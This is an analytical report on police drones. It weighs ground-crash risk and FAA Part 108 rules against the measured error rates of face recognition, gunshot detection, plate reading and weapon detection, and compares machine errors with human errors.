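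The last number in the formula, the chance of death, is easy to misuse. A 2023 draft of EASA's guidelines defines the area struck as the ground on which a person would be expected to die, so multiplying that area by a one-in-three chance of death may count the chance of survival twice. But a value of 1 is probably too high for a small drone, since the child in Sheerness survived.

SORA turns this arithmetic into ground risk classes. A drone up to a metre across, with a top speed of 25 metres per second, starts in class 5 over the suburb, class 6 over a dense city centre and class 7 over a crowd. Operators can lower the class, for instance by showing that most people below are indoors or by fitting a parachute and providing evidence that it works. SORA doesn't cover flights that remain above class 7. The final class and the risk of meeting other aircraft together determine how much proof the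 operator must supply. At the lower levels of proof, the authority may accept the designer's own statement about the design, while the top two levels require a full type certificate, as crewed aircraft do.

SORA has separate targets for mid-air collisions. It allows fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mainly responsible for avoiding each other, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. SORA doesn't count injuries, so its ground-risk target would not include the Sheerness crash.

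Whether 3.3 deaths per million hours is tolerable depends on how much the drones fly and what they achieve. At that rate, a city that flew 10,000 hours a year would expect one death in about 30 years, and a thousand agencies flying 1,000 hours each would together expect about three deaths a year. If drones averted one in a hundred of the deaths Charlton counts, they would prevent about a dozen a year, more than they caused. But that fraction is a guess, and the people the drones killed would be bystanders.

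### What the accident records leave out

The failure rate is the least reliable number in the formula. *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (2022) finds that most of these rates come from expert opinion. Studies assume one accident every 10,000 or 100,000 flight hours. One group estimated a rate from actual malfunctions but did not disclose its data.

Police forces in England and Wales made 82,624 drone flights in the year to 31 May 2026, UKNIP reports. If the average flight lasted 20 minutes, they flew about 27,500 hours. At one failure per 100,000 hours, the whole fleet would have one crash every three or four years. At one per 10,000, it would have two or three a year. A police drone crashed in Sheerness during that year and another in West Bridgford the day after it ended, and there may have been more. The higher rate therefore looks closer to the truth,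 though two crashes are too few to be sure. Forces could give a much better answer just by publishing the hours flown and crashes for each model.

The quality of the accident reports varies too. The AAIB didn't fully investigate the Sheerness crash. It recorded what the operator told it, and said a full investigation would not have added anything useful for aviation safety. DroneXL (2026) found this troubling, with good reason. An investigator could have asked why a rapid deployment left no time to look for wires, and that question applies to every rapid deployment. The AAIB (2026) also warns that it can't assure the accuracy of its record-only entries.

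Some crashes become public only by chance. Taylor's police did not disclose theirs until a local news outlet obtained the records through a freedom-of-information request. Counts based on press reports will therefore be too low, and they will probably miss harmless crashes most often. Those crashes matter for the formula because the drone has failed just as badly whether it falls on an empty lawn or on a person.

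### American waivers and the Part 108 rule

American police need a waiver from the FAA to fly drones beyond visual line of sight. Each waiver exempts one agency from a rule, on conditions the FAA sets. EFF notes that the waivers behind the recent surge are exemptions from Part 91, the general operating rules for aircraft. At roughly 100 waivers a month, the FAA probably can't study each city's rooftops and flight paths in much depth.

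The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace this case-by-case system with standing rules for routine flights. It covers operator certification and "detect and avoid" equipment, which finds other aircraft and keeps the drone clear of them. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects that Part 108 could transform emergency response if the FAA gets the safety design right.

Congress gave the FAA until September 2024 to publish the proposal. The agency published it almost a year late, on 7 August 2025, and then had 16 months to issue a final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, four days before that deadline, the final rule was still under review at the White House office that vets federal regulations, where it had been since July.

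The main dispute is over right of way, which the proposal would generally give to drones over crewed aircraft. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) lists four exceptions. A drone would have to yield to any aircraft that is broadcasting its position, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), or flying over the most densely populated areas.

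The proposal would give drones priority over aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Supporters argue that a drone can avoid a broadcasting aircraft fairly easily but needs radar or good cameras to find one that isn't broadcasting, and that the rule would push more pilots to broadcast. Critics replied that the rules would change from place to place and confuse everyone. A police drone flying from a suburb to the city centre might have priority over a non-broadcasting helicopter for the first mile and have to yield to it for the second. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the original comments concerned right of way, and that the FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks in January 2026 to ask about it again. One suggestion was a portable device that would let older aircraft broadcast cheaply.

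The Canadian collision supports the critics on one point. It is hard to see how a pilot could yield to a drone that is nearly invisible from the cockpit, and the Cessna's crew were actively looking. The exceptions would have required the drone to give way because the Cessna was landing, but the drone's only traffic receiver could not detect the plane. The exceptions would protect aircraft that don't broadcast their position only if drone operators had a better way to detect them than an ADS-B receiver, such as the ground radar that Redmond's police chief wants to add.

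Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Both had failed at Buttonville, where the Cessna's crew announced their approach by radio but the police drone pilot, whose radio was tuned to the same frequency, did not notice.

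## How often do automated systems misread a scene?

Recognition software compares an image or a sound with stored examples, scores how closely they match, and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold that somebody chose. The same product can therefore look excellent or useless depending on the threshold, the clarity of the image and the rarity of what it is meant to detect. Face recognition has the best error figures, but they come from cameras on the ground, not drones.

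### Face recognition and the base rate

In live face recognition, software finds each face in a video, turns it into a list of numbers, and compares those numbers with ones made from photographs on a watchlist. Relatives and lookalikes can produce close matches, and a turned head or a shadow can make the software miss a real one. When the British Transport Police use the technology, an officer compares the two pictures after an alert and decides whether to approach the person.

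Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 10 of them are wanted, and the software flags 9 of the 10. If it also flags 1 in every 1,000 innocent people, it produces about 100 false alerts, and only 9 of the 109 alerts, or 8%, are right. If it instead flags 3 innocent people in a million, it produces 0.3 false alerts on average, and about 97% of alerts are right. Even at the higher false-alert rate, the software labels about 99.9% of the crowd correctly, so a headline accuracy figure is little help to a buyer judging how reliable the alerts are.

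The table sets this example beside two real cases from London.

| Case | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, 1 false alert in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Example, 3 false alerts in a million | 100,000 | 0.3 | 3 | 97% |
| London streets, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 10 | about 3 | about 99% |
| London railway stations, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | about 2 | 0% |

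The street figures cover the year to September 2025. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the number of false alerts, and the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests. The force had not published a newer annual report by November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

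The South East Londoner reports that 0.56% of alerts were false in 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. If the 10 false alerts were 0.56% of the total, there were about 1,800 alerts, or six for every 10,000 faces. That is more than six times the rate in the worked example, so people on the list must have been fairly common among the passers-by. A correct alert only means that the person was on the list. Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against surveillance, points out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

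In a railway trial between February and July 2026, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments and got one alert, which was wrong, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The trial cost more than £320,000. Its false-alert rate per face was about as low as the Met's, but it produced no correct alerts, either because hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past or because the software missed those who did. A drone patrolling ordinary streets might well do no better, unless it was looking for somebody already thought to be nearby.

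The railway trial used an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. Police in Western Australia used the same algorithm and got 209 alerts from more than 900,000 faces, an alert rate over 100 times that of the railway trial. The watchlists, thresholds and crowds presumably differed, so a force can't predict its own results from someone else's results with the same algorithm.

Small samples can also make a force's system look more accurate than it is. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts in three months, none of them false. With so few alerts, the underlying rate of false alerts could still be as high as 5%.

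None of these figures includes misses. In an ordinary deployment, if a wanted man walks past the camera and the software does not flag him, nobody finds out. To count misses, a police force has to run a test, putting volunteers on the watchlist and having them walk past the camera.

Rare errors can still be serious for the people involved. Officers in London held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. Police in the United States jailed a Tennessee grandmother for nearly six months based on a face recognition result, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

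### Differences between groups

Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts were of Black people. The Met says that the sample is very small and that the imbalance is not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of the people scanned were Black, the probability of getting eight or more Black people out of ten by chance would be about 5%. If the crowd matched London's population, which is about 13.5% Black, it would be about 4 in a million. The crowd probably didn't match, because the police choose where to put the cameras. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) says that more than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations. The Met's claim could be true, but only if about half of those scanned were Black or the Met tested something else, such as the error rate per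 alert.

The number of false alerts seems to depend heavily on the match threshold. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's live facial recognition system at several thresholds. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that false alerts increased at the lower thresholds, and that significantly more Black people than white or Asian people were wrongly flagged. The system also failed to recognise Black women more often than any other group.

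The National Physical Laboratory (2025) later found much larger gaps in a different system, the Cognitec software that British police used to search the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software returns possible matches. The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return a candidate even though the person is not in the database. Quinn reports the results in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

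| Group | False positive identification rate | False candidates in 1,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 searches |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 searches |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 searches |

These rates apply at a lower threshold setting, and the rate for Black women was particularly high, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The 5.5% rate is not directly comparable with the Met's 0.0003%, because a database search runs against more than 19 million photographs, so a lookalike is far more likely to turn up, and the search is meant to produce candidates for staff to check. The software was also an old version, which Cognitec released in 2020 and has updated several times since, as Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* explains.

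Police forces knew about the trade-off. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces complained when a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, and got the biased version back. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), and called it disappointing that nobody had told it earlier.

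The Home Office says it has bought replacement facial recognition software with "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. It now plans to offer the software to police forces in 2027. It also wants a law requiring forces to show independent evidence that their systems don't discriminate by age, gender or race.

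The imbalance in the 2023 test would be a particular concern for a police force that put face recognition on a drone. Distant, tilted faces tend to score lower even when the match is correct, so the software would miss more wanted people at the usual threshold. The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, but the imbalance appeared in the test when the threshold was lowered.

### Gunshot alerts

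A gunshot detector is a network of microphones on poles and buildings. When several microphones pick up the same bang, software locates the source, mainly by comparing when the sound reached each one. Fireworks, backfiring cars and construction noise can sound like gunfire. With ShotSpotter, the best-known system, company staff review each sound before the police get an alert, according to CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026). Its error figures therefore measure the software and the reviewers together.

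Denver has the newest large set of official figures. From 2020 to June 2026, the city received 25,217 alerts. Officers found shell casings at 6,672 of them, or 26%. The alerts led to 655 arrests, about one for every 38 alerts, and the recovery of 721 firearms.

Denver's police respond to an alert only if it involves three or more shots, matches a 911 call, or comes from a known hotspot, according to Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology* (2026). If the 25,217 alerts include some that nobody attended, officers found casings at more than 26% of the places they searched. A similar rule could prevent some needless drone launches, but police could miss a single shot that nobody reported. Denver is letting its gunshot detection contract expire at the end of 2026 and plans to invite new bids.

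A smaller trial in New Orleans, covering about five square miles, went worse. An advocacy group, Innocence & Justice Louisiana, reviewed the alerts from June 2025 to February 2026 and found thousands of alerts but few confirmed shootings, and public reports tie the system to one arrest, according to Hoodline (2026). The police then advised the city against a long contract, partly because they questioned how much the system added to ordinary 911 calls.

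Older audits reached similar conclusions. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) found that alerts rarely produced evidence of a gun crime. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) found that 13% of the city's alerts matched confirmed shootings.

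Police and critics disagree about how to classify the other 87% of alerts. *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them* (Tuccille, 2026) quotes a report by Jonathan Hofer of the Independent Institute, a think tank, that gives "false-positive rates" above 80% in major cities. Those rates include every unconfirmed alert. Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits* reports the New York police's objection that they can only confirm a shooting if they find evidence such as casings, damage, video or a witness. Their objection is reasonable, because a revolver keeps its casings, people pick casings up, and officers searching in the dark overlook them. But a vendor would also be wrong to count an alert with no evidence behind it as a success.

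At least 13% of New York's alerts were for real gunfire, as were an unknown share of the rest. The term "false-positive rate" is misleading here because it normally means the share of harmless bangs that trigger an alert, and nobody knows how many fireworks correctly triggered no alert. The number of missed shootings is also uncertain, because a list of alerts can't include them.

This dispute matters less when deciding whether to launch a drone, because a flight to a real gunshot that left nothing to see is still a wasted trip over people's homes. SoundThinking (2026), which makes ShotSpotter, says it published 200,876 alerts in 2025. If a drone had flown to every one, and police had found casings at 26% of the locations, as in Denver, nearly 150,000 flights would have gone to places where police found no casings. The dispute matters much more once the drone arrives, because a pilot who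 has been told of gunfire will be looking for a gun.

Automated systems also need the correct location. Roanoke, Virginia, abandoned Flock Safety's Raven gunshot detectors after 41 had been installed, 30 of them in the wrong places. One cause of the misplacement was that someone had typed "Grange Ave." instead of "Orange Ave." more than once. These errors were not acoustic, but launch software that relied on a sensor's mistyped address could send a drone to the wrong street.

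### Number plates

A plate reader photographs a passing vehicle, and software reads the characters and checks them against a list of wanted plates. Flock's readers also record the vehicle's make, model, colour and body type, according to DroneLife (2026). After a match, users can send a docked drone to the alert's coordinates, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*.

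Plate-reading software confuses similar characters, such as 8 and B, and may match a plate from one state with the same number from another. It can also read a plate correctly and still produce a bad alert if the owner has recovered a stolen car but nobody has updated the list of stolen cars. A test of reading accuracy alone would not detect that problem.

A misread plate causes a false alert only if the wrong reading matches a plate on the list of wanted cars. Suppose 1 car in 10,000 is wanted and 1 in 1,000 wrong readings matches a listed plate. If the software misreads 1 plate in 100, about 91% of its alerts will be right, but if it misreads 1 in 5, only about 29% will be. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fixed roadside camera and a moving drone need separate accuracy figures.

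Flock and BRINC don't seem to have published a misreading rate for their drones. BRINC's founder told The American Bazaar that police could read license plates with its new Guardian drone "even from significant altitude", but that statement doesn't specify the altitude or the error rate.

### Height, angle, movement and darkness

Some of the missing information can be estimated from geometry. CJTTEC gives the specifications of BRINC's Responder drone: a full HD camera, which produces a picture 1,920 pixels wide, with a 60-degree field of view and 42x total zoom. The width of the scene is

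**width = 2 × distance × tan(half the field of view)**

At 120 metres, roughly the 400 feet at which the Dallas drone flew, the picture covers about 139 metres and each pixel about 7 centimetres. Zooming in narrows the view and puts more pixels on the object.

| Object | Approximate size | Pixels across, no zoom | At 10x optical zoom | At 42x, if all optical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 15 cm | 2 | 21 | 87 |
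| Handgun | 20 cm | 3 | 28 | 116 |
| American number plate | 30 cm | 4 | 42 | 175 |
| Person lying down | 170 cm | 24 | 236 | 989 |

Without zoom, software might find a person but has almost no chance of recognising a face or a gun. The last column is probably too generous, because a "total" zoom figure often includes digital zoom, which enlarges the pixels without adding detail. Strong zoom also narrows the view to only about 3.3 metres across at 42x, so a small camera movement can lose the target.

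Flying lower helps because each object appears larger in the image. Miami Beach's drones have a ceiling of 150 feet, where an object would measure more than two and a half times as many pixels across as it would from 400 feet.

From directly overhead, a camera sees the top of a head and the roof of a car. To view a face from 30 degrees above the horizontal, a drone flying at 120 metres has to be 240 metres away from it, and doubling the distance halves the number of pixels across the face. Watchlist photographs usually show people from the front, so even a sharp picture from above is a poor match for them.

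Movement blurs fine detail. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles an hour) moves 15 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, enough to smear the characters on its number plate into each other. An exposure of a thousandth of a second cuts the smear to 1.5 centimetres but needs ten times as much light, which a street at night doesn't provide.

Thermal cameras work in darkness because they detect heat. They can find a warm body in a field, but they show little of the detail that distinguishes faces, and they usually can't read a license plate because the paint and the metal are at nearly the same temperature. They also tend to have lower resolution than ordinary cameras. The thermal camera on one common DJI drone is 640 pixels wide, a third the width of full HD.

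Compressing live video to send it over a mobile network also removes fine texture and small changes between frames, and it removes more when the signal is weak. Recognition software on the drone can work from the original image, but in the control room it may have only the compressed stream. The same software could therefore perform differently in the two places, so vendors should specify which one their accuracy figures apply to.

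### People and weapons

Axios' *AI drones are America's newest cops* (2025) lists finding missing people, monitoring crowds and assessing active shootings among the tasks of police drones. The usual software for these tasks is an object detector, which developers train on many labelled images. It draws boxes around parts of a new image and gives each box a label and a score, such as "person, 0.83".

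Finding a person is the easier task because a body is large and, at night, often warmer than its surroundings. Animals and sun-warmed rocks can still cause false alerts, and trees can hide a person completely. In a search for a missing child, it makes sense to set the detection threshold low and accept many false alerts, because each one takes the pilot only a few seconds to check, while the child may die if the system misses them.

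Weapons are harder to identify because a handgun is small, partly covered by the hand, and can look like a phone or a tool from above. Guns are also rare in drone footage. Suppose software scans 10,000 people over a year, 20 of whom are holding a gun, and detects 16 of those 20. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 100 of the others, it will produce about 100 false alerts, and only 14% of its gun alerts will be correct.

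A video camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames in an hour, so even an error rate of 1 in 100,000 frames means about one false alert per hour of flight. Developers can reduce false alerts by requiring the object to appear in several frames in a row, but a phone held at a misleading angle may look like a gun in all of them.

The best argument for sending a drone first depends on the opposite judgment, that a person is unarmed. The Dallas pilot who saw a phone and the Queen Creek officers who saw that a veteran held nothing were both ruling out a weapon. The dangerous error in such cases is missing a weapon that is there. Software that finds no gun in a patch of three pixels provides little evidence that there isn't one, but a screen with no warning box could still reassure an operator. A vendor would need to publish its software's miss rate, by distance and lighting,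 before anyone could sensibly rely on it to rule out a weapon. None of the drone makers discussed here seems to have done so.

### Searching video in words

A newer kind of recognition uses general-purpose AI models, which attempt any task described to them in words. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025) explain in *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* that a vision-language model converts an image and a sentence into numbers in the same mathematical space, so software can measure how well a picture fits a phrase. A drone can then follow an instruction such as "inspect solar panels for damage" without anyone having trained a separate detector for damaged panels. Their survey covers uses including farming, disaster response and security, and it lists the reliability of data and models as an unsolved challenge.

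The clearest police example is Flock, which announced a tool for searching records and images in ordinary language in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police have used Flock's FreeForm search at least hundreds of times to look for people rather than cars. One search was for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", and some mentioned the person's race. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* describes another Flock tool that watches part of a city until someone who fits a description appears.

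Flock is also testing OS Investigate, which has a chatbot and draws on cameras in 6,000 communities. An officer can ask it to find people by their appearance or by how they drive, without a name, a license plate or a reported crime, according to Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*. Flock says the product may change before it goes on sale.

These accounts are mostly about fixed cameras. It isn't clear how many of the tools already work on video from Flock's drones, though there is no obvious technical barrier to using them that way.

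Flock warns users that its search can make mistakes, but the warning doesn't indicate how often. A single error rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because a model that reliably finds orange vests may be poor at finding knives.

Even a system that recognizes every feature correctly can lead police to the wrong person. If 1 person in 500 is a heavy-set man in a black and white hat, a search of 100,000 people will correctly return 200 men. At most one is the man the police want, so an officer who treats a match to the description as an identification will be wrong about at least 199 of them.

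## Is it enough for a machine to err less than people do?

Recognition software makes mistakes, but so do the people who do the same work now. New York police shot Amadou Diallo in 1999 after mistaking his wallet for a gun. *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns* recounts how officers shot Stephon Clark in his own backyard in 2018 after mistaking his phone for one. If a machine would make fewer such mistakes, refusing to use it means accepting deaths that it would have prevented. Supporters of this comparative standard only have to show that the machine errs less than the police do now, not that it is nearly perfect.

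### The argument from self-driving cars

Kalra and Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, made this argument about self-driving cars in their report *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled American road deaths over several decades, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios. In one, people can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are only 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect, and they have saved 580,000 lives by 2070.

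RAND's researchers ran 500 scenarios. According to the abstract of the full report, waiting to introduce self-driving cars never meant fewer deaths in the long term, though in some cases the totals were comparable. Early introduction usually saved more lives in the short term too. Kalra still didn't want the cars on sale the moment they beat the average driver. She thought a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry, so the right threshold was probably between slightly better and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the report.

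Delay has victims in policing too, even if nobody can name them, though the effect is probably not the same size. In the early scenario, self-driving cars take 40 years to reach 80% of the miles driven, so a late start loses decades of benefit. A police force can buy drones much faster. London's force had nine flying within eight months of starting its trial, so waiting a year there would lose roughly a year's benefit.

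The model also assumes that cars improve by driving more. A crash is hard to overlook, so developers can learn from it. Misses by recognition software usually go unnoticed, so developers won't learn about them from another thousand flights unless somebody checks for them.

The United States counts its road deaths, which came to more than 37,000 in 2016, but nobody seems to keep a similar count of how often officers or drone pilots mistake one object or person for another. The human error rate therefore has to come from experiments and a few studies of real cases.

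### How often people get it wrong

People are surprisingly bad at matching strangers' faces, even when it is their job. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at their own desks in the Sydney Passport Office. For each student who came to the desk, the officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed that person. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. Real fraud is probably harder to spot, because the test photographs were only days old and the researchers had to choose each impostor from a small group of students.

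Length of service made no difference to accuracy. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79% and the general public 81%, not a significant difference. But some officers made no mistakes on a test, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing gives 50%. A machine that is more accurate than the average officer may therefore still be less accurate than the officer a force would pick for the job.

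*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared people with software on the same difficult pairs of photographs. It measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random pair showing one person gets a higher similarity rating than a random pair showing two people. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Forensic face examiners, who had three months to finish the test, had a median of 0.93. Untrained people with a talent for faces, known as superrecognisers, had a median of 0.83, and students had a median of 0.68. An algorithm from 2015 matched the students. The best one from 2017 scored 0.96, though 35% of the examiners beat it. Algorithms have improved since, and there is no reason to think people's accuracy has.

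The best results came from averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm. The median score was 1.0, better than the algorithm alone or two examiners together. Combining them helps when the person and the software make different mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* found that examiners, superrecognisers and algorithms can reach similarly high accuracy in quite different ways. Superrecognisers, for example, decide quickly and lean towards answering "same person", while examiners decide slowly and don't favour either answer.

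Pairing everyone with the machine isn't always wise, though. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the answers that 73 people, from students to examiners, gave for 84 pairs of faces. The machine alone scored 0.947. Averaging its ratings with each person's raised the mean score to 0.962, but about a quarter of the pairings did worse than the machine alone. Using the machine alone whenever the person scored more than 0.092 below it raised the mean to 0.969. The researchers chose that cut-off using the same answers they then scored, so a new group of people would probably gain a little less.

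Eyewitness identification depends on memory as well as perception. In a police lineup, the witness sees one suspect among several "fillers", people the police know are innocent. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, analysed 348 real lineups in Houston. Witnesses picked the suspect 114 times, a filler 104 times and nobody 130 times, so 48% of those who made a pick chose a person known to be innocent. *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* cites another set of 1,039 real lineups, in which the figure was about 40%.

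Real lineups can't directly show how often witnesses pick an innocent suspect, because nobody knows for certain which suspects are guilty, but laboratory studies can measure how often they pick an innocent person. In the six-person lineups of the *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, 62% of people picked the culprit when he was in the lineup, and 24% picked somebody when he wasn't.

Confident witnesses do much better. Wixted and Mickes estimate that about 97% of the confident suspect identifications in Houston would be right if half the lineups contained the culprit. They estimate from a model that only 35% did, which would lower the figure somewhat. They also analysed an online experiment with five simulated viewing distances. A third of the participants identified a suspect confidently after seeing the culprit from 10 feet, but fewer than 3% did so from 210 feet. Those few were still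 right 89% of the time. The participants seem to have known when they'd had a poor view. Software that has to label every object, however blurred, would lack that advantage.

For decisions to shoot, the human error rate depends heavily on the test. *A Reasonable Officer* (Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues, 2022) tested 122 Canadian officers in a staged call at an apartment, using pistols that fired laser pulses. The officers' heart rates rose to about 150 beats a minute, and 27% of them made at least one lethal-force error. *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück, 2024) tested 52 German police cadets with video scenarios on an indoor range and found no wrongful shootings. A vendor could make the same software look much better than people, or worse, by choosing which of these studies to compare it with.

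Neither study measured the work that drone software would take over. The closest human comparison is a drone pilot in a control room, who has a zoom lens and faces no physical threat. That pilot probably makes fewer mistakes than an officer at the door, but no study seems to have measured how many mistakes such pilots make.

### Weighing false alerts against misses

An error rate treats every error as equally bad. A better comparison multiplies each kind of error by its cost:

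**expected cost = false alerts × cost of a false alert + misses × cost of a miss**

Suppose a person and a machine each check the same 1,000 people for weapons. The numbers are invented, and the harm from one false alert counts as one unit.

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 30 | 10 |
| Misses | 2 | 6 |
| Total errors | 32 | 16 |
| Expected cost if a miss costs 1 unit | 32 | 16 |
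| Expected cost if a miss costs 5 units | 40 | 40 |
| Expected cost if a miss costs 20 units | 70 | 130 |

The machine makes half as many errors as the person, with 20 fewer false alerts but 4 more misses. It is the better choice if a miss is no worse than a false alert, and the person is better if a miss is 20 times as bad. The two are equally good when a miss is five times as bad, because 20 divided by 4 is 5. A council therefore has to decide only whether a miss is more or less than five times as bad as a false alert, and doesn't need an exact value for either error.

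The answer depends on the task. In a search for a lost child, where a miss is by far the worse error, the person in the table would be the better choice. In a search for stolen cars, a miss means the owner waits longer, while a false alert may lead officers to stop an innocent driver at gunpoint. The machine would be the better choice for that search, even though the error counts are the same.

Lineups show the same difference. When a witness picks a filler, the police know it is a mistake and don't arrest the filler. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* calls such errors relatively harmless but picking an innocent suspect dangerous, because it adds to the police's existing suspicions. McKinley and Peterson (2023), in *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, report that mistaken witnesses contributed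 to 261 of 397 wrongful convictions (66%) that DNA evidence later overturned. This shows how much harm witnesses' errors can do, though 66% isn't their error rate.

The machine's supporters can fairly reply that its threshold is adjustable. If misses do serious harm, the machine might still outperform people at a lower threshold, so the comparison should use the threshold that suits the task. An AUC score isn't enough for this comparison, because it averages over every possible threshold and the police have to choose one.

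An experiment gives a rough idea of how much harm a false report of a gun can do. *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* tested 306 working officers in a firearms simulator and varied what a dispatcher told them. Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force* gives the results for a man who quickly pulled a phone from his pocket. With no update from the dispatcher, 28% of officers shot him. That rose to 62% when the dispatcher had said he appeared to be holding a gun, and fell to 6% when the dispatcher had said he appeared to be talking on a phone.

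Suppose that a drone films such a man and that its pilot or a program radios either "gun" or "phone" to officers. If the reports are right 90% of the time, officers would shoot about 12 of every 100 such men (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 62). If they are right 95% of the time, officers would shoot about 9. Even if the reports were right only 61% of the time, officers would shoot no more of these men than they would with no report. These figures are a strong argument for sending a drone, and for having the program make the report if it is more accurate than the pilot.

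But the calculation covers only unarmed men, so a program could score very well by reporting "phone" every time. Reporting "phone" when the man has a gun could get an officer killed, and Forensic Magazine gives no figures for armed men. Officers may also react differently on duty than in a simulator.

### Cheap checks multiply

Comparing error rates makes sense if the number of checks stays the same, but automation makes each check cheaper, so police are likely to do more of them. If officers make 1,000 checks and get 2% wrong, they make 20 mistakes. If software gets 1% wrong but the force now runs 5,000 checks, it makes 50 mistakes, so 30 more people are affected even though the error rate has halved. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* raises a similar concern about passport control, where the number of checks makes even small error rates a problem.

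Some automated checks replace no human work. London's police scanned more than 3 million faces in a year, and nobody would have asked officers to compare that many passers-by with a watchlist. Without the software, those people would have gone unchecked, so it doesn't help much to know that the software does the job better than an officer would. Kalra and Groves allowed for this kind of change by including in their model a variable for how much self-driving cars would alter the amount people drive.

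More checks also find more wanted people. If 1 check in 100 finds a wanted person, 5,000 checks will find about 50 and 1,000 checks about 10. Finding 40 more could well be worth 30 more mistakes, depending on what the 40 had done and how the mistakes affected people. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a force that checks five times as many people will probably check many it has less reason to suspect.

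This defence is reasonable, but it no longer relies on the software making fewer errors than people do. The force would be arguing that more checking is good, and it should have to show that separately. A council that accepts only that the software is more accurate can let it replace the old checks and cap the number of checks it makes.

### One fault can repeat everywhere

Drones running the same program may all make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas officers in different cities usually make different mistakes on different days. Suppose 500 forces install an update that makes the program label a popular black phone as a handgun in low winter sun. Officers across the country could draw their guns on people holding phones on the same afternoon, even if the program's error rate over the year stayed below the officers' rate.

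Shared faults also make second opinions less useful. In the 2018 study, Phillips and colleagues found that averaging the ratings of four face examiners produced a median score of 1.0, because their separate mistakes tended to cancel out. Two copies of one program will give the same answer to the same picture. Even adding a second algorithm to the pairing of an examiner with the best algorithm brought no improvement, though that pairing's score was already close to the maximum.

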